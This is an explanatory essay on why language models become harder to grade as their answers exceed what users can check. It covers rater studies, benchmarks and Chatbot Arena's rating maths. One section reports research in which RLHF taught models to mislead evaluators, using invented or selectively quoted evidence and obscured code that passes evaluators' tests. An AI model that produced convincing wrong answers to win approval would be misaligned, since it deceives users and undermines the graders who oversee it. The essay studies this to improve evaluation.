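# Why language models get harder to evaluate as their answers outgrow what ordinary users can check

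## What a person must know to judge an answer

Large language models are computer programs that write text in reply to requests. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on them. To evaluate a model, people give it many requests, grade its answers and combine the grades into a score they can compare with other models' scores. Developers use these scores to decide what to train for and which version to release, and customers use them to choose a product. Much of the grading has relied on human readers, whose verdicts are only as reliable as their ability to check the answers. This limit mattered less when models mostly handled everyday requests. People now ask models questions in medicine, law, mathematics and software that they could not answer themselves. Since 2021, much of the grading has moved from workers paid by the task to members of the public who vote, and then to professionals. Throughout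 these changes, it has been an open question what a score means when the graders cannot tell right answers from wrong ones.

### One question, two answers

Suppose a woman takes a low dose of methotrexate, a drug that damps down the immune system, once a week for rheumatoid arthritis. A doctor who does not know her prescribes the common antibiotic trimethoprim for a bladder infection, and she asks a chatbot whether she can take the two together. Consider two possible answers, equally long, polite and well organised. According to the first, a short course is fine, and she should take her weekly dose as usual, drink plenty of water and avoid painkillers such as ibuprofen, which are the drugs to worry about because they slow the removal of methotrexate by the kidneys. According to the second, she should speak to her prescriber or a pharmacist before she starts the trimethoprim, because the two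 drugs together can stop her bone marrow from making enough blood cells, and another antibiotic may suit her better.

The second answer is right. The NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service advises British prescribers to avoid the combination because of the risk of severe bone marrow suppression (*Managing interactions with methotrexate*). Medsafe, New Zealand's medicines regulator, gives the same advice in *Interaction reminder* (2022) and adds that some patients have died. The first answer is dangerous partly because so much of it is true. Ibuprofen does slow the removal of methotrexate, and patients should ask before they buy ibuprofen.

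The woman can see that both answers address her question, that she understands them, which has the kinder tone, and whether either is too long. She can also see that they contradict each other, which she would have missed had she received only one, but she cannot tell which is wrong. Common sense is little help, because antibiotics differ in how they interact with methotrexate. The NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service expects no interaction with metronidazole, allows a short course of penicillin with caution and monitoring, and advises against trimethoprim. Some knowledge of pharmacology would help a bit more, since methotrexate and trimethoprim both interfere with folate, but Medsafe describes the mechanism of the interaction as not fully understood and the evidence as a collection of case reports. Trying the antibiotic would not settle the matter quickly either, because harm can appear late.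 In one case, the patient's bone marrow failed more than two months after they finished a ten-day course of co-trimoxazole, which contains trimethoprim.

A user can check some answers against official guidance in a few minutes, provided she knows that they need checking and which pages to trust. Many expert questions have no such page. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025) examined 70 consecutive queries that health staff sent to the drug information centre of Hannover Medical School in 2023. All but two concerned an individual patient, and over half involved drugs whose effects on the body might add up or cancel out. Physicians sent 68 of the 70 queries, so even people with medical degrees wanted a specialist's answer.

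Expertise is specific to a subject, so which term describes a grader depends on the question. An *ordinary user* is someone who uses a model without professional training in the subject of the question, such as a surgeon asking about inheritance tax. A *crowd worker* rates texts for pay through an online marketplace, usually without training in the subject. A *domain expert* has professional or doctoral-level training in the subject. A *grader* is any of these people, or a model that judges answers.

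Ordinary users can sometimes judge medical answers. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 lay people fifteen short chatbot answers about chest pain, rashes, headaches with disturbed vision, heartburn and a feverish child. Denecke and Gabarron classified five of the answers as inaccurate, but no clinician checked the classification. The share of participants who accepted the inaccurate advice as accurate ranged from 11% for heartburn to 36% for headache, and inaccuracy lowered trust by about two points on a seven-point scale. Each complaint had only one inaccurate answer, so these results are weak evidence about which complaints are harder to judge. Most participants did not accept the bad advice, though a fair number were undecided. They had probably met these ailments before, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for questions about methotrexate.

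### Correctness and preference

*Correctness* is whether an answer is true, or does what the user asked, whatever a reader thinks of it. *Preference* is which of two answers a person says is better, for whatever reason. The two often match, since people tend to dislike an answer when they notice an error in it. If they miss the error, they may prefer the incorrect answer.

The Hannover study rated language and information separately. Three medically trained evaluators compared replies from physicians and ChatGPT without knowing which was which. They recorded the quality of the information, the quality of the language, any factual errors they spotted, and which reply they thought better. One of them, a hospital doctor with four years' experience, gave the two sources similar marks for language but marked ChatGPT's information lower. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, an early model, so the result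 doesn't show how good current systems are. The doctor could judge the content separately from the fluency because he knew the subject. A patient reading the same two texts would have had little besides fluency to judge them by.

Some questions should never be settled by asking users which answer they prefer. In *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, the engineer Chip Huyen gives the example of a model that is asked whether mobile phone radiation causes brain tumours and lets the user choose between "yes" and "no". Developers who train on such choices teach the model what people like to believe. Huyen also describes a person who asks a mathematics question because they don't know the answer, and then has to choose between two different solutions.

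For other requests, preference is the right thing to measure. No fact settles which of two songs is better, and Huyen notes that a listener can often say which one she likes more even when she could not score either. The same goes for the tone of a condolence letter or the style of a product description. People can also recognise great prose or painting without being able to produce or even explain it, which *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) treats as a separate, aesthetic kind of gap between judging and making. The asker is also the best authority on whether an explanation made sense to her and was useful.

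Usefulness is hard to judge, though. The patient would have found the reassuring answer about trimethoprim very useful, because it let her get on with her treatment. Most real requests involve both usefulness and correctness. The reader of a contract summary can judge whether it is clear, but whether it is faithful to the contract is a question of correctness, and a single vote for "the better summary" doesn't show which of these influenced the voter.

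### When checking is easier than producing

Checking is usually easier than doing, and sometimes far easier, so one might hope that none of this is serious. *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei, starts with two examples. A Sudoku can take an hour to solve and a minute to check. A team of engineers may need years to build a large website, but anyone can see within minutes whether it works.

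A person can show that a program is wrong without reading its code, by running it on an input whose correct output they know. Suppose a model has written a function that should return the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 15 and 20 it should return 5, and any other output shows that the function is faulty. Returning 5 is much weaker evidence that the function is correct, because one that merely subtracted the smaller number from the larger would also return 5. The error would show only with another pair, such as 12 and 20, for which it would return 8 instead of 4. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) bases an evaluation method on this asymmetry. A verified counterexample establishes that an answer is incorrect, while failure to find one establishes only that the answer has not yet been refuted. The paper's example from mathematics is a fifty-page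 proof. A reader who may be unable to certify the whole proof could still decide whether one disputed step follows from the step before.

In other tasks, checking an answer saves little or no work compared with producing it. Wei observes that verifying the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Checking every claim in an essay can take longer than writing it. A grader can easily reject a book summary that is gibberish, but may have to read the book to judge one that reads well. A long legal memo is even harder to check because its value depends partly on its completeness. A lawyer can look up each case in the memo and confirm that it exists and supports the point, but she has to repeat the search herself to be sure that no contrary ruling is missing.

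Tasks with many acceptable answers can even turn the usual order around. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) has a neat case: produce two networks of points and lines that differ in structure. Anyone can do it by drawing one with more lines than the other. Deciding whether two large networks that someone else has drawn are secretly the same, with the points shuffled, can be very hard. (The paper calls this check NP-hard, which is more than anyone has proved.)

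Measurements of the gap between solving and checking need to account for what a checker could score without any skill. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models solved very difficult mathematics problems and then judged the steps of their own solutions, with human annotators' verdicts as the standard. The models judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had got right when solving, which the paper takes as grounds for optimism about checking. But a checker that approved every step would score exactly the share of steps that were right, and where most steps were wrong, a checker that rejected every step would score higher than that share. Davidson and colleagues correct for this in their own experiments. If *α* is the share of wrong answers among those being checked, a checker who always gives the more common verdict is right max(*α*, 1 − *α*) of the time, so only accuracy above that level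 counts. With one wrong answer in ten, a checker has to be right more than 90% of the time to show any skill. The same correction is needed for people, because a crowd worker who approves every answer from a good model will score highly without any skill at checking.

The difficulty of evaluation depends on the task as well as the model. A Sudoku solution is no harder to check when a better model produces it, but a summary is, because better models make fewer of the clumsy sentences and obvious blunders that used to reveal a bad one. Better models also lead people to ask for things further from what they know. Huyen notes that most people can spot a mistake in a first-grader's sum, but few can spot one in doctoral-level mathematics.

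### Three ways of scoring

Evaluators have three main ways to turn answers into a score, and each puts the necessary knowledge in a different place.

The oldest is comparison with an *answer key*, the reference answers that a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) treats as correct. With a key that reads "avoid the combination", a grader who has never heard of methotrexate can mark both of the answers above, because an expert has already done the checking once for every model that takes the test. Software tests work in much the same way. A key also helps when the grader is a machine. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026), on data about solar cells, an AI grader with a computed key reproduced the true scores almost perfectly, but without one it accepted 46.6% of the wrong answers that came from database queries. The key itself must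 be right, and the question must have an answer someone can write down beforehand, which rules out open-ended requests because they have too many good replies to list.

A *rubric* is a list of criteria, often with points, that a grader uses to score a single answer. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, ask that the criteria be explicit, organised, separable from one another and open to independent checking. The criteria can be broad dimensions, such as accuracy and completeness, marked separately, or small yes-or-no items. For the patient's question, the small items might be that the answer advises against combining the drugs, names bone marrow suppression as the reason, tells her to contact her prescriber or pharmacist, and lists warning signs such as a sore throat, mouth ulcers or unexplained bruising. An ordinary user could check all of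 these by reading the answer. An item like "contains no false statement about drug interactions" would require the grader to judge those statements without the rubric's help. But without that item, an answer could meet every other criterion and still include a harmful error that the rubric's writer had not foreseen.

In a *pairwise comparison*, the grader sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The method needs nothing written in advance, can be used with any request, and works where quality is a matter of taste. Statistical models called Elo and Bradley-Terry convert many of these picks into one rating per language model. But the grader gets no help, so the only knowledge that enters the score is what graders already know or look up.

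Suppose, for illustration, that a fifth of the people who vote on the two methotrexate answers know enough to recognise the right one, and vote for it. The rest judge by style, and 65% of them choose the wrong answer because it is a little more reassuring. The right answer gets 20% of the total vote from the first group and 28% from the second, so it loses with 48%. If *k* is the share of voters who can recognise the right answer, and *s* is the share of the rest who prefer the wrong one, the right answer receives *k* + (1 − *k*)(1 − *s*) of the votes. It loses when *s* exceeds 1/(2(1 − *k*)), which is 62.5% when *k* is one fifth. Adding ten thousand voters of the same kind would shrink the margin of error around the 48%, but the wrong answer would still lead.

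## From 2021: experiments on what untrained raters miss

In the methotrexate example, the share of voters who could recognise the right answer was an assumption. To measure such a share, researchers need to know something about the texts that the raters don't, such as who wrote each one or which of its claims are false. Early experiments of this kind, including a large one from 2021, tested something simpler than correctness.

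### Guessing who wrote a text

At the time, researchers often judged a text generator by whether readers mistook its output for human writing. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) ran this test with 780 crowd workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker read five stories, news articles or recipes of just over 100 words. People had written some, and OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) or GPT-3 (2020) had generated the rest. Workers who saw GPT-2's text correctly judged whether a passage was human or machine-written 57.9% of the time. With GPT-3 the figure was 49.9%, no better than chance, yet workers still answered "definitely" rather than "possibly" about half the time.

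Clark and colleagues also sorted 150 of the workers' explanations for their verdicts. Of the reasons given, 47% concerned form, such as spelling, grammar and tone, and 25% concerned content. Workers disagreed about whether the same feature, such as a spelling mistake, pointed to a human or a machine. After reading a story written by GPT-3, one worker was sure that a machine could not have come up with a pirate who wanted to be at home with his wife and son.

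Brief training helped a little. Advice to look for repetition and false statements, and to ignore grammar, brought accuracy to 52%. Three practice passages with explained answers brought it to 55%, and practice with pairs of passages brought it to 53%. Only the 55% differed significantly from the result without training, and only when Clark and colleagues pooled the three kinds of text. After the practice passages, half of the workers' reasons concerned content, so the training did change what they looked at, even though it didn't make them much better at the task.

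A reader who can't recognise a machine's prose could still be good at finding its mistakes, so the 49.9% is weak evidence of how well raters judge correctness. The raters' explanations matter more for grading, because a rater who looks mainly at spelling and tone will miss an error in a well-written answer.

Later work found that some untrained readers can reliably identify machine-written text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) collected verdicts on 300 non-fiction articles, half written by people and half by much newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Four annotators who did not use language models for writing were near chance on the first 60 articles, labeling 57% of the machine-written ones and about 52% of the human ones as machine-written. But five people who often wrote and edited with such models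 did very well without any training or feedback, and their majority vote was wrong on only one of the 300 articles.

So ordinary users can get good at spotting machine-written text just by using chatbots a lot, but the skill is mostly knowledge of the models' habits. The most common clues were words such as "vibrant" and "crucial", followed by formulaic sentences and vaguely optimistic endings. One of the five annotators caught at least 87% of the machine-written articles from the earlier models, but only 17% from a newer one, OpenAI's o1-pro, and none when o1-pro's text was also meant to seem human. Russell and colleagues chose articles that need no special knowledge to understand or judge, so we can't tell from the near-perfect vote whether these annotators would have noticed a false claim about a drug.

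### Crowd workers and English teachers

In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (2021), Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer had crowd workers and three English teachers rate stories from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and likability. Each of the 200 prompts had one story by a Reddit user and one by GPT-2. The crowd workers had good records and came from English-speaking countries.

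When workers saw one kind of story at a time, they hardly distinguished between the two. GPT-2's stories got 3.44 for relevance, and the human ones got between 3.46 and 3.71, depending on the day Karpinska and colleagues ran the task. The teachers gave 2.54 and 3.82. On coherence, the two groups gave GPT-2 almost the same mark, 3.73 from the teachers and 3.82 from the crowd, and the teachers stood out mainly by rating the human stories higher. (The paper's text makes the teachers look harsher on GPT-2 than they were, because it compares their marks for GPT-2's stories with the crowd's marks for human ones.)

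Much of the crowd workers' trouble came from rushing. About 42% of the ratings came from workers who typically spent less than 40 seconds on a story and its four marks, and one typically spent 13. When they reached GPT-2's stories, the crowd workers sped up, while the teachers slowed from an average of 70 seconds to 87 because they were trying to work out what the author could have meant.

The ratings changed substantially when workers saw both stories for a prompt side by side. They gave GPT-2 2.70 for relevance against 3.49 for the human story, and 3.39 against 3.83 for coherence. Karpinska and colleagues think that workers become more generous after reading one incoherent story after another, and that seeing a better story alongside makes them stricter again. This is good evidence for pairwise comparison, at least where anyone who reads both texts can see the fault, as when a story wanders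 from its prompt. Not everyone could spot the wrong answer about trimethoprim this way.

The teachers' advantage seems solid for these stories. They had marked all the human stories first and GPT-2's a week later, so a shift in their standards could have explained some of the difference in marks. *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023) avoided this problem by giving three other teachers the two kinds in random order. They too preferred the human stories on everything except grammar, where the preference was unclear. But teachers also make mistakes. When two of Karpinska and colleagues' teachers reviewed together the stories they had disagreed about most, one of them departed from their own earlier mark in about a fifth of cases because of lapses of judgement.

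*Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, cites work in which crowd workers could still judge several qualities of a text reasonably well but had great difficulty judging whether it was useful or repetitive. Their difficulty with usefulness casts some doubt on the common view that users can at least tell what helps them.

### Answers with planted errors

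By 2023, researchers had begun to rank chatbots by asking people to choose between two answers. *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) tested this method with planted errors. Wu and Aji picked 40 questions that need no expertise, such as how to deal with stress, and had GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, write twelve versions of an answer to each. The versions were about 100 or 50 words long. Some were correct, some contained minor or major factual errors, and some had the spelling or grammar of a person still learning English. Wu and Aji checked the answers by hand and edited those that did not fit the intended version.

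Wu and Aji showed crowd workers every pair of versions in both orders, and 377 people made 5,280 comparisons. A second group of 20 annotators judged 200 of the pairs. Wu and Aji call them experts, but they qualified by having a master's degree from an English-speaking country, not training in the subject of the questions, so "graduates" is a better name for them here. Wu and Aji then converted the choices into Elo scores, in which the gap between two scores predicts how often one side beats the other. A gap of zero predicts 50% and one of 100 points predicts 64%, with ties counting as half a win. The scores for eight of the versions were as follows.

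| Version of the answer | Crowd workers | Graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| One minor factual error, about 100 words | 1074 | 1137 |
| Several minor factual errors, about 100 words | 1032 | 1024 |
| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Spelling mistakes, about 100 words | 1041 | 1138 |
| Grammatical mistakes, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 |
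| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| Several major factual errors, about 50 words | 937 | 832 |

In the crowd's ratings, a long answer lost 66 points for having several major errors, while a correct answer lost 121 for being half as long. A long answer with several major errors therefore ranked above a short correct one, and the gap implies that the long answer would win about 58% of the time. Among the graduates, the short correct answer would win about 69% of the time.

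Wu and Aji also had raters judge accuracy separately from helpfulness and language, which should have removed the advantage of length. Crowd raters still scored short answers with several major errors at 955 for accuracy and short correct ones at 963, a gap so small that the correct answer would win only about 51% of the time.

The crowd workers seem to have been inattentive to nearly everything except length, so the table doesn't quite support the paper's title, which suggests that they cared about style and not facts. Broken grammar lowered a long answer's score with the crowd by only 76 points, hardly more than major factual errors did. Some workers may have chosen almost at random, which would bring all the scores closer together, but random choices alone could not put the long false answer above the short true one. Workers could also rush, because they had to wait only 20 seconds before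 submitting a verdict, and most people need about twice that time to read two answers of 100 words.

Lack of knowledge doesn't explain much of the paid crowd's poor performance either. One answer with major errors recommended treating stress with ten cups of coffee a day, five hours of television and "Floga", a combination of yoga and flute playing. Readers didn't need medical training to doubt that advice. Minor errors, such as invented names and wrong numbers, were much harder to catch without looking them up. Planted errors are a fair test of whether people read carefully, and the crowd did badly, but someone who had asked about her own stress might well have questioned the coffee advice. The graduates' scores are less certain than the crowd's because each version appeared in only about 33 of their comparisons. Luck could have moved a score by some tens of points, but not by enough to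 explain the 270 points they took off for major errors.

### Confident wording

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) studied errors that models had made on their own. Five language models of that year summarised news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions. For some of the answers, the researchers added a hidden instruction to sound either authoritative and persuasive or cautious and uncertain. Crowd workers then marked each answer for several kinds of error, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers marked a subset of the answers themselves to estimate how many errors there really were. They left out answers in which the model had declined to help.

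| Instructed tone | Answers with factual errors, according to the researchers | According to the crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 12.5% | 7.1% |
| No instruction | 20.3% | 4.3% |
| Assertive | 24.6% | 2.2% |

The researchers found factual errors twice as often in assertive answers as in cautious ones, but the crowd reported errors less than a third as often in the assertive answers as in the cautious ones. The cautious answers had fewer errors partly because they tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. This doesn't explain why the crowd found so few errors in the assertive ones.

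The researchers' own marking is the experiment's weak point. They knew their hypothesis and could recognize an assertive answer when they read one, and they concede that their ratings are not strictly unbiased. The subset was also small, with 300 answers across five styles, because Hosking and colleagues varied the complexity of the language too. The 24.6% therefore probably represents about fourteen answers and the 12.5% about six. The direction of the result is believable, because the gap between the crowd and the researchers is large in every style and grows with assertiveness, but the exact ratios are not very reliable.

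Carelessness is a less convincing explanation here than for the planted errors. In an earlier part of the study with a similar set-up, Hosking and colleagues had inserted answers to a different question, and the workers gave these the lower mark more than 97% of the time. Workers also marked the misplaced answers as less factual, although an answer to the wrong question can be true and they had been instructed to judge facts regardless of the request. They seem to have formed a general impression first and let it influence their other ratings.

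Even the errors that raters notice may count for little in their overall verdict. Hosking and colleagues had one group of workers mark errors in 900 answers and another group give the same answers a single score for quality, then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of text the user had supplied lowered it much less. More assertive answers tended to get higher scores (a correlation of 0.68), though this alone can't show whether assertiveness raised the scores or whether better answers seemed more assertive to raters. A single preference score can therefore fail to reflect an error either because the rater overlooks it or because the rater sees it and doesn't mind much. Public rankings later introduced statistical corrections for style, but correcting for visible features like length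 doesn't show which answer was true.

### Thirty minutes with a search engine

Wu and Aji had avoided questions that need expertise, but GPQA, a benchmark by Rein and colleagues, contains only such questions. It has 448 questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four possible answers. Domain experts tried to write questions that a web search would not be enough to answer, and other people then attempted them to test whether the experts had succeeded.

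According to the summary in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), specialists who had or were working towards a doctorate in the relevant field answered 65% of the questions correctly, or 74% after discounting mistakes they recognised in retrospect. Highly skilled people from outside the field answered 34% correctly, despite having unrestricted web access and spending more than 30 minutes per question on average.

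Random guessing would score 25%. If people either know an answer or guess evenly among the four options, someone who knows a share *x* of the answers scores *x* + (1 − *x*)/4 on average. A score of 34% then corresponds to knowing 12% of the answers, and 65% to knowing about 53%. The assumption is crude, since people can often rule out an option or two, but it shows how little these outsiders gained from half an hour of searching.

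GPQA tests answering rather than grading, but the two tasks are similar here because the outsiders only had to recognise the right answer among four options. Those options came without any reasoning, while a chatbot's answer usually includes plenty. A grader who could never have solved the problem may still spot a slip in the algebra or look up a reaction that the answer relies on, and so do better than the outsiders' 34%. But a fluent argument may also persuade someone to accept a wrong answer when they would have been undecided between four bare options.

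The questions were also meant to be hard for outsiders, so the 34% doesn't indicate how well ordinary users would do on the average question for a doctor or a lawyer. It does show that intelligent, patient people with internet access can do very poorly on well-defined questions that specialists can often answer.

Models have improved a great deal on GPQA since it appeared, when GPT-4 scored 39%. By 2026 the benchmark's hardest part, a set of 198 questions called Diamond, had become a standard test for leading models. Diamond contains only questions that both specialists who checked them answered correctly and most outsiders got wrong. Specialists score highly on Diamond because its questions were chosen this way, so it isn't fair to compare a model's Diamond score with the 65% that specialists scored on all 448 questions.

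### Training on approval

In the experiments so far, errors occurred by accident or because a researcher had planted them. Developers also use human ratings to train models, and this could change which errors remain. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, developers collect people's ratings of answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and then adjust the chatbot so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. If people overlook certain errors, this training will not remove them, and it may favour whatever makes errors easier to overlook.

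Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens in practice. In one task, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a short program. For each task, people judged the answers that a small model, with about seven billion parameters, gave to 250 questions before and after RLHF. Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the arguments and had three minutes for each. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run the code on their own test cases. Judges earned more money for correct verdicts.

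Wen and colleagues knew which answers were right because several readers without a time limit had determined the answers to the questions about the passages, and each program had to pass an average of 34 tests. The table shows the changes from before to after training.

| What the training rewarded | Answers approved | Evaluators' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
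| Arguments that evaluators without a time limit would accept | up 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Arguments that voters on a public site, Chatbot Arena, would prefer | up 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs that pass two simple tests | up 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The evaluators approved more answers because they accepted more wrong ones. In the first row, they ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing between two possible verdicts. Approval in that row rose by only 6 points, while acceptance of wrong answers rose by 24. The two figures cover slightly different sets of questions, but together they suggest that the evaluators also rejected more right answers.

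After training, the models' arguments for wrong options used selectively quoted or invented evidence. The arguments were internally consistent but contained subtle mistakes about cause and effect. The wrong programs were harder to read, contained fewer of the common errors that people look for, and passed the tests that the evaluators wrote. Training that rewards approval, and rewards a convincing wrong answer as much as a right one, is enough to produce these results even if neither the model nor its developers intend to deceive anyone.

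Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available, because evaluators in a pilot study had written about 2.4 simple tests per program. One objection is that such a reward could be expected to produce programs that pass simple tests and fail harder ones, as it did. Wen and colleagues defend the reward as a fair stand-in for human judgement because it correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as well as the evaluators correlated with one another (0.63) and better than true correctness did (0.49). Still, the result for Chatbot Arena votes is more telling, since developers have used such votes in practice.

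The small size of the models also matters. A model with little room to improve at a task can gain approval only by other means. A larger model might have gained some of the extra approval by being right more often, which would have made the same training look much more benign. Hosking and colleagues saw a hint of the same effect in a somewhat larger model, Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF and sounded more assertive than other models whose answers people rated equally good. But the models they compared differed in many other ways, and they call this evidence preliminary.

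The evaluators also had too little time to read the passages, which ran to about 5,000 tokens, or close to 4,000 words, and would take most people a quarter of an hour. In three minutes, they could search for a few sentences but otherwise had to trust the argument. People without a time limit had found the right answers in the same passages, so these evaluators lacked time rather than knowledge. The outsiders in GPQA had half an hour per question but not enough knowledge to use it well. Similarly, a patient with a question about her prescription may have all evening to check the answer but not know enough pharmacology to judge it. Wen and colleagues conclude that evaluators need more help, and other researchers had been testing AI assistants for that purpose since 2022.

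### Older models and what has changed since

All the models in these experiments are old by 2026 standards, which affects the results in different ways. The English teachers' advantage over the crowd came largely from stories that wandered off their prompts. Current models seldom write such stories, so the result doesn't show that teachers would still have that advantage. Newer models also make fewer factual errors, but the remaining ones are probably harder to see without clumsy writing around them. Untrained raters might therefore miss a larger share of these errors, though none of the experiments tested this.

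Fewer errors help users, who can be less careful with a model that is usually right, but they are less helpful for evaluation. If raters approve a share *r* of right answers and a share *w* of wrong ones, they will approve *cr* + (1 − *c*)*w* of the answers from a model that is right a share *c* of the time. If they treat two models alike, the gap in approval equals the gap in correctness multiplied by (*r* − *w*). With *r* at 90% and *w* at 65%, a model that is right 95% of the time beats one that is right 85% of the time by only 2.5 points of approval. The ranking is still correct, and with enough raters the gap will be clear.

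The ranking stops being correct if raters accept one model's errors more readily than the other's. Suppose the weaker model's errors are more convincing, because of its training or just a more confident manner, so that raters accept 85% of them instead of 65%. Its approval rises from 86.25% to 89.25% and passes the better model's 88.75%, although it is wrong three times as often. These numbers are invented, but Wen and colleagues measured a rise of about 20 points in the acceptance of wrong answers.

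The raters in all these studies were also paid to judge answers to other people's questions. People with a stake in the answer may take more care, and the lay readers in Denecke and Gabarron's study mostly did not accept bad advice about familiar ailments. An experiment closer to the methotrexate case would use answers containing a current model's natural errors on questions that need professional training, and give them, with no time limit, to people who want to know the answers.

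## 2023 to 2024: public voting becomes the standard measure

Since spring 2023, anyone has been able to ask chatbots their own questions and vote on the answers at Chatbot Arena, a free website. LMSYS, a group of researchers from Berkeley and several other universities, built the site after training their own chatbot, Vicuna. Wei-Lin Chiang, one of the founders, recalled in a Latent Space podcast interview, *In the Arena*, that their biggest difficulty was showing that Vicuna was better than its rivals when a new one came out every week.

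### Why fixed tests were not enough

Most benchmarks in 2023 were fixed lists of questions with an answer key. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the site's founding paper, argues that such lists leave out the open-ended requests people make in practice. The questions also end up in later models' training text, so a model can score well from memory. And for many complex tasks, nobody can write a definitive answer.

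In the interview, Chiang gave the example of an email, which people find easier to compare with another than to grade by itself. His co-founder Anastasios Angelopoulos added that testers can't label a chatbot's answers in advance, because every new model writes different ones. LMSYS had used GPT-4 to grade Vicuna, but in the launch announcement, *Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) wanted a system, like the one chess already had, that could rank many models without testing every pair and place a new one after relatively few trials.

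### How a vote works

A visitor types any request, and the site sends it to two models, labeled only Model A and Model B. After reading the answers side by side, the visitor can continue the conversation or vote for A, B, a tie, or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so a famous name can't sway it. LMSYS also discards conversations that mention a model or its maker. Voters give no reasons and don't have to know anything about the subject.

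The first week brought 4,700 votes. Then the number of users fell, and Angelopoulos remembers a time when the project didn't look promising. But by January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast 240,000 votes, 77% of them on conversations in English. Competition helped, since each developer wanted to be first on the list. LMSYS also let developers test unreleased models on the site under false names. By the middle of 2024, users had cast more than 1.5 million votes on more than 100 models, and a conference slide by Chiang and colleagues listed Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among the adopters. ZDNet Korea reported that when Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, presented Gemini 2.5 Pro in May 2025, he advertised its first place on the site's leaderboard.

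### Elo ratings

To turn votes into a ranking, LMSYS first used the Elo system from chess. Each model has a rating, and only the gap between two ratings matters. If *A* and *B* are the two ratings, the first model should win this share of votes:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400))

The 400 only sets the scale of the ratings, so that a model 400 points ahead should win ten votes for every one it loses. People tend to read far too much into smaller gaps.

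| Gap in rating | Expected share of votes for the higher-rated model |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 51.4% |
| 50 points | 57.1% |
| 100 points | 64.0% |
| 200 points | 76.0% |

After each vote, the system moves both ratings. The new rating of the first model is

new *A* = *A* + *K*(*S* − *E*)

where *E* is the share the formula predicted, *S* is the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss, ½ for a tie), and *K* controls how far a single vote can move a rating. With *K* at 32, a model that is 200 points ahead gains about 8 points for a win, which everyone expected, and drops about 24 for a loss. Its opponent's rating moves by the same amount in the other direction.

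The order of the votes also affects the ratings. Suppose two models start level and meet twenty times, again with *K* at 32. The first wins ten in a row, then the second wins ten in a row. Their record is even, but the second model finishes about 130 points ahead because recent results count for more. That makes sense for chess players, who improve or decline, but not for a fixed version of a language model, which doesn't change between votes.

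A smaller *K* makes ratings steadier, but a strong new model then takes longer to reach a high rating. As a compromise, LMSYS shuffled the votes into 1,000 different orders and combined the results. This gave stable ratings, but the margins of error were too wide. LMSYS switched methods in December 2023 and explained the change in an update, *Chatbot Arena* (2023).

### The Bradley-Terry fit

The Bradley-Terry model uses the same formula for the chance of winning. It fits the ratings to all the votes at once, rather than updating them after each vote, and chooses the ratings that make the full record most probable. With these ratings, each model's predicted wins, added up over all its opponents, equal its actual wins, so a small case can be solved by hand.

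Suppose models A, B and C have met 30 times in each pairing, and A beat B, B beat C and A beat C, each by 22 votes to 8. That gives A 44 wins, B 30 and C 16. B won half its votes and the results are symmetrical around it, so A's rating must be as far above B's as C's is below. If the odds that A beats B are *r*, the odds that B beats C are also *r*. Adding rating gaps multiplies the odds, so the odds that A beats C are *r*². A's predicted wins are 30*r*/(1 + *r*) against B and 30*r*²/(1 + *r*²) against C, and together they must equal its actual 44. With *r* = 2 they are 20 and 24, so the odds that A beats B are 2 to 1. That is a gap of 400 × log₁₀ 2, or about 120 rating points. If B has 1000 points, A has 1120 and C has 880.

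The totals now match, but every pairing is off by two votes. The fit has A beating B 20 times instead of 22, and beating C 24 times instead of 22. Because the fit gives each model only one score, A can't be equally far ahead of B and C while B is well ahead of C.

LMSYS counts a tie as half a win and half a loss, which narrows the gaps between ratings. If a model wins 45 votes against another, loses 25 and ties 30, it gets credit for 60 wins in 100 and a rating lead of 70 points. If ties were excluded, its lead would be 102 points.

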